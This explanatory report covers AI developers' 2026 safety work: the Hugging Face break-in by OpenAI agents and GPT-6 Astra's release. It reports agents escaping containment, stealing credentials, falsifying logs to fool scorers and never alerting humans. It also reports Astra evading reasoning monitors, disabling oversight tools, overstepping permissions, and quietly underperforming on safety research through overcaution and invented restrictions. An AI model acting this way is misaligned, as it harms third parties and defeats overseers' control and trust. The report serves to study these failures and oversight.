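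This estimates the risk for a particular question, but a developer also needs to know which questions people will ask. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish between the risk posed by the worst question and the total risk across all questions. The total can be high even if no single question is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many users.

New abilities create a different gap, because people ask a model for things they think it can do. Conversations with an older model therefore contain few of the tasks that people will bring to a more capable one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. All four releases they studied belonged to the GPT-5 series and were used in much the same product. A change like the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model could make the method's forecasts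 wrong.

The method is also unsuited to testing a model against attackers. When an old conversation contains an attempted jailbreak, the attacker was responding to the old model's refusals, and the simulation ends before anyone could respond to the new model. OpenAI therefore uses simulation in addition to testing by people and programs that actively try to break the model.

Many of the forecasts depend on graders being able to read the model's reasoning. For example, OpenAI counts a statement as an invented fact if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a later model stopped indicating this in its reasoning, the measured rate of invented facts would fall even if the model misled users just as often.

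OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered this ambiguity in o3. In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, it did so in 95.2% of runs partway through training, and its reasoning showed metagaming in 54.9%. In the released model, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or was still thinking about the grader without writing it down.

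The problem had become more pressing by the time of GPT-6 Astra. The AI news outlet Transformer reports that Astra mentioned that it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning, so it may have recognised tests more often than it mentioned them. Tomek Korbak, one of the developers of deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, and he saw no good substitute for monitoring it.

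A model that rarely misbehaves in tests may have learned to evade detection. For this reason, the evaluation group METR (2026) wrote after reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which one copy of a model tried to get another to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that ruling out learned evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

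## Are warning signs noticed and acted on in time?

A developer may have evidence that its models are misbehaving and still fail to act, because the people who could stop the work never see the evidence or don't understand it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and had also seen agents access the internet without permission.

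### From the first signs to the break-in

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other, but they could install software from a repository inside the company. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the repository gradually became a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it describe what followed:

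| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the repository | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the repository until it failed | Responders found the takeover, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the repository |
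| July 7–8 | Reached the internet by a new route and started another message board | Resumed hacking tests and did not notice the new activity |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Were by now targeting OpenAI's own research systems | Learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in, and asked as a customer whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | Took administrator control of part of those systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
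| July 20–21 | Lost access as responders shut them out | Connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

The alert on June 27, two weeks before the first intrusion at Hugging Face, was the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. Responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. But when the repository failed a week after the alert, the leaders of the response did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered.

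OpenAI treated the failure as a security breach, and repaired and rebuilt the repository. This fixed a weakness in its safeguards and happened to erase the agents' messages, but it did not correct the main model's tendency to look for weaknesses. OpenAI had trained that model while the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available, and within two days of the rebuild, agents running on that model had found replacements for both.

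At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not know about this for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the company connected it to Hugging Face only after finding Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files.

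OpenAI also responded more slowly that day than the agents acted. About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The missed warnings also mattered for the next release, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 without having understood what its agents were doing. It had scheduled the general release for July 9, after the June alert but before the break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that release, played a small part in the attack. Customers received the model with safeguards that were missing from the tests, so the incident does not show that they were in similar danger.

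### Why nobody stopped the tests

OpenAI's technical report attributes part of the problem to how the company handled warnings. Misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into the company's categories of safety or security incidents, and understanding it required people from several specialist teams. A security engineer might see a damaged server and repair it, while an alignment researcher would want to know why agents that should have worked alone were cooperating. The company has since had to define more clearly when staff should pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

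A warning prevents harm only if somebody notices it, recognises what it means, tells a person who can stop the work, and persuades them to do so. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently, about 41% of warnings (0.8^4) would lead to a stop. Better monitoring mainly helps people notice warnings, which they had already done in late May and again on June 27.

The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI includes in its products. There, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions. OpenAI switches the classifiers off in hacking tests to find out the most a model can do. After the incident, it ran new tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some of these tests,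 which the technical report calls preliminary.

OpenAI already used monitors to watch agents' written reasoning for trouble in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but nobody was monitoring it during these tests. The need to measure a model's full ability does not explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only watches for trouble does not make a test easier or harder.

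OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the alert it actually received. The estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how soon it would detect a different kind of failure. An earlier alert would also have helped little if staff had responded as they did on June 27.

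The design of the tests made misbehaviour more likely. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in hacking into programs, each through a particular flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than customers get, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for ways out.

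Training had unintentionally rewarded some of this behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

OpenAI now requires monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It also paused some training while it strengthened its controls. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. If most alarms are false, the rule could often interrupt work unnecessarily,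 and staff may start to dismiss real alarms.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's offices and a review of about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used that board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

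The agents were trying to cheat, but most did not need Hugging Face to get the answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they had developed a way to produce the answer to any exercise within four hours. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. Many attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

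Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part or objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it considered this manipulation. But over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in.

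None of the agents alerted a person. A search of the records found only three to six that had considered it. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI is now training agents to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. But in this case, OpenAI could not have relied on agents to report each other, even though hundreds of them knew what was happening.

The agents also worked hard to falsify records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. These were small tests of a method for fooling the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. But the investigators relied on the same records, so a method meant to fool the scorer could also mislead people who later try to work out what happened.

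The investigation had other limits. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made errors, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential information from their report, though they judged that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI responded, and they could not run the main model. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of what they might do in other circumstances.

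METR wants investigators to have more access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI failed to act on warnings, but other developers' models have behaved in similar ways.

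### Power-seeking or cheating

The agents sought access that their task did not allow. They collected passwords, took administrator control of systems and shared their gains with hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own exercises and were pursuing access that might be useful to the group.

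The argument against calling this power-seeking is that the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. In the same sample, 97 of the 100 were interested in the scorer, and for about 60% it was the main motive, though the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. One of the most influential agents seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the exercises, although its record ends soon afterwards. Some agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments that might crash them, because the results could help others. An agent whose main goal was to stay in operation would have avoided such experiments.

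OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams when given a tool for doing so. The agents may have carried this habit over to the message board, where they treated requests from strangers as instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but ran it after another agent posted "GO", so it seems to have acted more from misplaced obedience than from ambition.

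But a model can seek power without wanting it for its own sake, and these agents sought access for something as minor as a test score. In this respect, the incident supports the theory of power-seeking. It is little evidence for the more worrying claim that a model would hide such an aim until it could succeed, because the agents acted at the first opportunity and wrote down their reasons. It more closely resembles the danger Christiano describes, in which models trained to earn high scores take increasingly drastic steps to get them.

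Security experts and AI researchers drew different lessons from the incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many such cases. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argued that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views are reasonable. The agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without a route to the internet, whatever their goals. But OpenAI had tested the isolation of its environment and believed it was sound, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A developer that depends on containment has to find such flaws before its agents do.

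### What OpenAI tells outsiders

OpenAI first announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, one day after finding the connection. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in. In other cases, OpenAI said nothing until outsiders had made the facts public.

The best-known example concerns a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. On September 4, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts there by AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had been active that spring. OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had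 already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, only after others had reported it.

OpenAI's explanation shows why a developer needs a rule for disclosing minor incidents. Posts on an abandoned wiki may do little harm, but they can reveal that agents have found a way to communicate that their developer did not intend. If outsiders had known about this in the spring, they could have asked whether OpenAI's other agents were doing the same. OpenAI had the information to ask this itself, but questions from outsiders would have put it under more pressure to answer.

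On September 16, OpenAI published its framework for deciding which cases of misalignment to disclose. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- A case that is ready for disclosure should become public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation should become public within 12 business days.
- A complex case, especially one that affects other organisations, can take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates.

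OpenAI employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders. According to IT-Online, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. It now gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour, important changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety. This is a better standard than waiting for serious harm, since the message board of late May would have qualified for disclosure long before the Hugging Face break-in.

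However, the Hugging Face incident would have fallen into the slowest track. The framework also depends on somebody recognising that a case matters, so publication deadlines would not have helped on June 27 if the staff who knew about the message board had seen no reason to flag it. Because OpenAI decides which cases to investigate and publish, outsiders still cannot check what it leaves out.

OpenAI published its first six cases with the framework, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model looking for earnings figures found somebody else's exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. In another, an unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to its own working notes to ignore its developer. OpenAI found 27 such notes. It published the case 13 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders could not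 ask about it before the launch.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, most of them from May or June. Outsiders therefore often learned of a problem months after it happened, by which time OpenAI had usually released another model. The rising number of published cases does not show that misbehaviour was becoming more common, because OpenAI was working through older cases and had said that its reports did not measure frequency.

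### Legal duties to report

California and the European Union both require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's requirement comes from its AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets detailed deadlines under the Act. OpenAI signed the code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

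| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
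| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods begin when the developer discovers the incident, so they may not start for weeks if the company fails to recognise what its staff have seen. Under the EU code, the developer must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke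 it.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would probably have depended on the last provision. A lawyer could argue that this provision applied because the agents falsified records and escaped from their environment, and because ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could also argue that it didn't, because the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, which may not count as deceiving the developer to get around its controls.

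The EU code applies more clearly to the break-in than to the wiki episode because it explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web points out that the wiki episode was neither clearly a security breach nor a case of serious harm. OpenAI's public statement about the break-in on July 21 came well within the five-day deadline, but a public statement does not replace a report to the EU's AI Office.

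The two systems also differ in enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. Neither system guarantees that the public will see a report. California keeps individual reports out of public records and is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027.

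Laws that require reports of serious harm cannot replace a developer's own response to early signs. The agents' first notes to each other had harmed nobody, so they would not have triggered either reporting duty. SB 53 adds some protection at this earlier stage. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and they may not punish safety staff who report a serious public danger. But both measures depend on the company or an employee recognising the danger first.

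Companies also need their own procedures for these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. An internal team first saw the message board that same month, so a written procedure did not ensure that the warning reached the right people. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in in August, Axios reports, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Their investigations may reveal more about what happened to the early warnings than OpenAI has published.

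## Do delays and fixes hold for the next, more capable model?

In the summer of 2026, early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be much better at hacking than any of OpenAI's earlier models, so the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI later published detailed comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported faults it had not understood at launch. This makes Astra the clearest case so far of a delay whose results outsiders can examine.

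### From the first warning to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

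On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

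Work on Astra did not stop for all of that time. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, and gave no exact dates for it. The large training run was for later versions of Astra, and smaller runs continued under stricter controls. Meanwhile, the company made a number of changes:

- It began moving programs that run model-written code into stronger sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach.
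- It cut risky work off from the internet more thoroughly, so that breaking into one system would not be enough to get online.
- It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and invested in using its own models to attack its defences continuously.
- It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training and tests.
- It applied its alignment methods at more stages of training, for example to make models more honest about what they had done.
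- It ran new rounds of attacks on the safeguards against misuse.

The monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On a fixed number of chips, that would leave about 17% less for the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI still added a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools, where it can stop a task automatically. The company warned that the system would sometimes stop legitimate work.

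Many of these changes protected OpenAI's own research systems. They may restrain the next agent that misbehaves in training, but they do little for customers, who depend on how Astra behaves and on the safeguards around the product.

### What improved

Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests of behaviour. The last three rows of this table, however, show changes for the worse:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
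|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests that used a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| Serious flags per 100,000 simulated coding tasks | 135 | 63 |
| Tried to get around a warning in a work task | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in office software, with instructions to ask first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Followed instructions to alter its written reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
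| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The rise in refusals is large, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favour. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers that it had instructed to beat GPT models, and the company expected earlier models to do worse on them. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's high refusal rates are some evidence that it can resist both unfamiliar attacks and those it was trained on.

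The result for serious flags comes from a deployment simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI staff. The company's monitor rated 73 of Sol's turns as serious and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand simulations if the two models were equally prone to such actions and the flags were independent. Minor flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol.

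In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script that allowed only reviewed code to go live, then tried to push unreviewed code through.

If customers give Astra twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, they will see about as many serious actions as before, even if the rate per task is halved.

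Some of the improvement was also possible without a new model. In the tests with office software, Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate fell by more than half, to 8.0%. A developer can make that change in hours. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, so the new model removed most of the failures that remained.

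### What worsened

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on what a model writes while it reasons. Astra writes less of this reasoning than Sol does and has more control over what it writes. To measure this control, researchers gave models problems along with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out incriminating thoughts.

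Astra can also do more without written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, with no written reasoning, it could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, though the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Transformer notes that Astra's reduced reliance on written reasoning came months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the world.

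OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use these abilities to avoid detection. It asked both Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing it deliberately. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a honeypot and mentioned that a monitor would see only its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, and none in some successful attacks, although nobody had told it to hide.

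Monitors that also have access to a model's actions did much better and caught every attack on the honeypot. But in one test, Astra followed step-by-step instructions to run a model outside OpenAI's monitoring and described the change as a permitted experiment. A monitor with access to all of Astra's actions and reasoning did not rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

In most of these tests OpenAI had asked Astra to misbehave, so the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide a long chain of reasoning inside ordinary text. It decided that Astra's better compliance with restrictions justified releasing the model despite the loss of visibility.

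However, the loss of visibility makes that greater respect harder to confirm, because the simulation's monitor also relied on written reasoning. If the monitor caught, say, 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it behaved no better. The real loss of detection is probably smaller, because deleting somebody's data looks suspicious whatever the model writes. But Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring about the suspicions Astra wrote down, but unwritten suspicions could still have affected its behavior.

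One outside measure of behaviour got clearly worse. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some of that rise may reflect greater skill, which a model needs to complete such an attack. That would still be a problem, because a model that oversteps its limits as often as its predecessor but succeeds more often does more damage.

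### What came to light after release

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled or weakened tools meant to catch their misbehaviour, according to TechCentral.ie. On November 4, OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some research meant to make later models safe, without telling the people who had asked for it.

Researchers had noticed Astra adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to test whether models commit sabotage made no progress for days, then progressed quickly once the team switched to another model. To check the pattern, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation to make one look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded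 items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while Sol showed essentially no gap.

Open refusals explain little of the difference. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of the report, says the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 after it also removed those in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to hold back help. The gap nearly closed, to 0.75 points, only when OpenAI removed every run in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

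OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and so did the tests before release. UK AISI watched Astra assist with safety research inside a simulated AI company and found no sabotage. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo cautioned that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

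OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Much safety research looks like things developers train models to refuse, such as writing jailbreaks or teaching a model to evade a monitor. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half.

Mowshowitz, the blogger known as thezvi, collected researchers' reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thought that safety research might be similar enough to forbidden work to make a model hesitate but not refuse. Neel Nanda replied to a more relaxed reading by pointing out that an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. Nate Soares saw the result as a surprise that showed how little developers understand about what happens inside their models.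 Caution seems the most likely explanation, since the performance gap depended so heavily on ethical doubts. The behaviour could still do harm, because researchers who get poor results without knowing why may abandon a method that works or underestimate what a model can do.

If caution is the cause, fixing one problem may have helped create another. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous hacking requests more reliably, and the gap between the two kinds of research grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders used in that training gave higher scores to quietly doing less than to either refusing or completing the task, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible. OpenAI also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting that set's effect from the final weights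 made the gap disappear, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone had caused the behaviour.

According to IT之家, OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20. Inc. Russia also dates the first complaints to late August. The delay had therefore given staff time to notice the problem, but OpenAI released Astra two weeks later. When it published its findings, 76 days after the first sign, it still had not found the cause.

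The effect seems much smaller in everyday use than in the test. Astra's reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of staff requests about safety and alignment, compared with 0.11% of those about capabilities. These rates are lower bounds, because in the test Astra usually underperformed without writing down such a decision. As developers hand more research to their models, even a modest gap would slow work on fixes relative to work on stronger models.

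### The models after Astra

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act beyond what users had authorised. The new version had corrected other faults, including a tendency to be lazy, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI had spent August making Astra more honest and more respectful of limits, but within weeks its close relative GPT-6.1 had lost some of that progress.

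OpenAI's tests caught the decline before release, so the correction loop worked in this case. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company kept the underlying model and planned to train it again with rewards for the right behaviour. The containment work was less successful. After another agent got past its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI again paused training on its most advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable.

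GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, kept most of the gains. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model faces harder situations and can more easily recognise a test.

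The results for ordinary cheating are more encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark of 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. This large gap suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, and that a highly capable model need not cheat often. But the benchmark compares different companies' models, so it does not show how much OpenAI has improved since August.

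### What the delay itself achieved

None of these results isolates the effect of the delay, because OpenAI did not release a version of Astra without it. Comparing Astra with Sol measures everything that changed between the two models. Astra's alignment work began with its pre-training data, and OpenAI describes the result as the culmination of several long-running projects, so customers would presumably have received some of the improvement even if the company had released the model in early August.

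OpenAI designed some of these tests around Sol's known failures. In the honeypot exercise, for example, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. When researchers choose a test because one model fails it, the next model will often look better, even if it has new faults that nobody has thought to test for.

A fairer comparison would use a copy of Astra saved on August 7. OpenAI could run that copy and the released model through the same tests, first without safeguards and then with the safeguards that existed on each date. The difference would be a reasonable estimate of how the 27 days changed the product. Some changes might be for the worse, since more training does not always make a model safer. Training increased both Astra's control over its reasoning and its tendency to underperform on safety research.

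Even that experiment would not measure the whole benefit, because better isolation in OpenAI's research systems may prevent an incident that never appears in any test of Astra. It also would not measure what OpenAI might have learned from customers during those weeks. The record supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer can use four weeks to build monitoring and strengthen its security, and still release a model with a fault that it has noticed but does not understand.

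### Repairs against growing abilities

While a developer repairs one model, the abilities of the best models keep growing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks this growth by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. Over *d* days, they therefore grow by

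2^(*d*/109.5) − 1

This gives a rough comparison with the repairs and delays of 2026:

| Interval | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension and repair of Fable 5 | 19 | 13% |
| Delay of GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 19% |
| From withholding Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 | 63 | 49% |
| From noticing Astra's underperformance to reporting it | 76 | 62% |

A company that can retrain a classifier in 19 days finishes well before models' abilities double. Diagnosing a fault in a model's training can take longer. By the time OpenAI could describe Astra's underperformance, the trend implied that models could complete tasks more than 50% longer than before, and the company still had to find the cause, correct it and check the result. A delay by one company also does little to slow the trend, because its rivals keep developing their models.

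Task length is an imperfect measure of danger because it measures only what a model can do. Harm also depends on what the model tends to do, who is using it and what protections surround it. Astra could handle harder work than Sol but broke fewer rules in most of OpenAI's tests. A time horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it is of little help with a failure that happens once in a million conversations. And METR's tasks are mostly about software, so we can learn little from them about biology or manipulation.

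Dangerous abilities also grow at different rates. Between Sol's general release on July 9 and Astra's on September 3, METR's trend implies growth of about 43%. UK AISI's estimate of how long a maths problem each model can solve without written reasoning rose almost ninefold. If that estimate is even roughly right, the ability to reason without writing it down, which weakens monitoring, grew far faster than the general trend, and a developer that planned its safeguards around the trend would have been unprepared.

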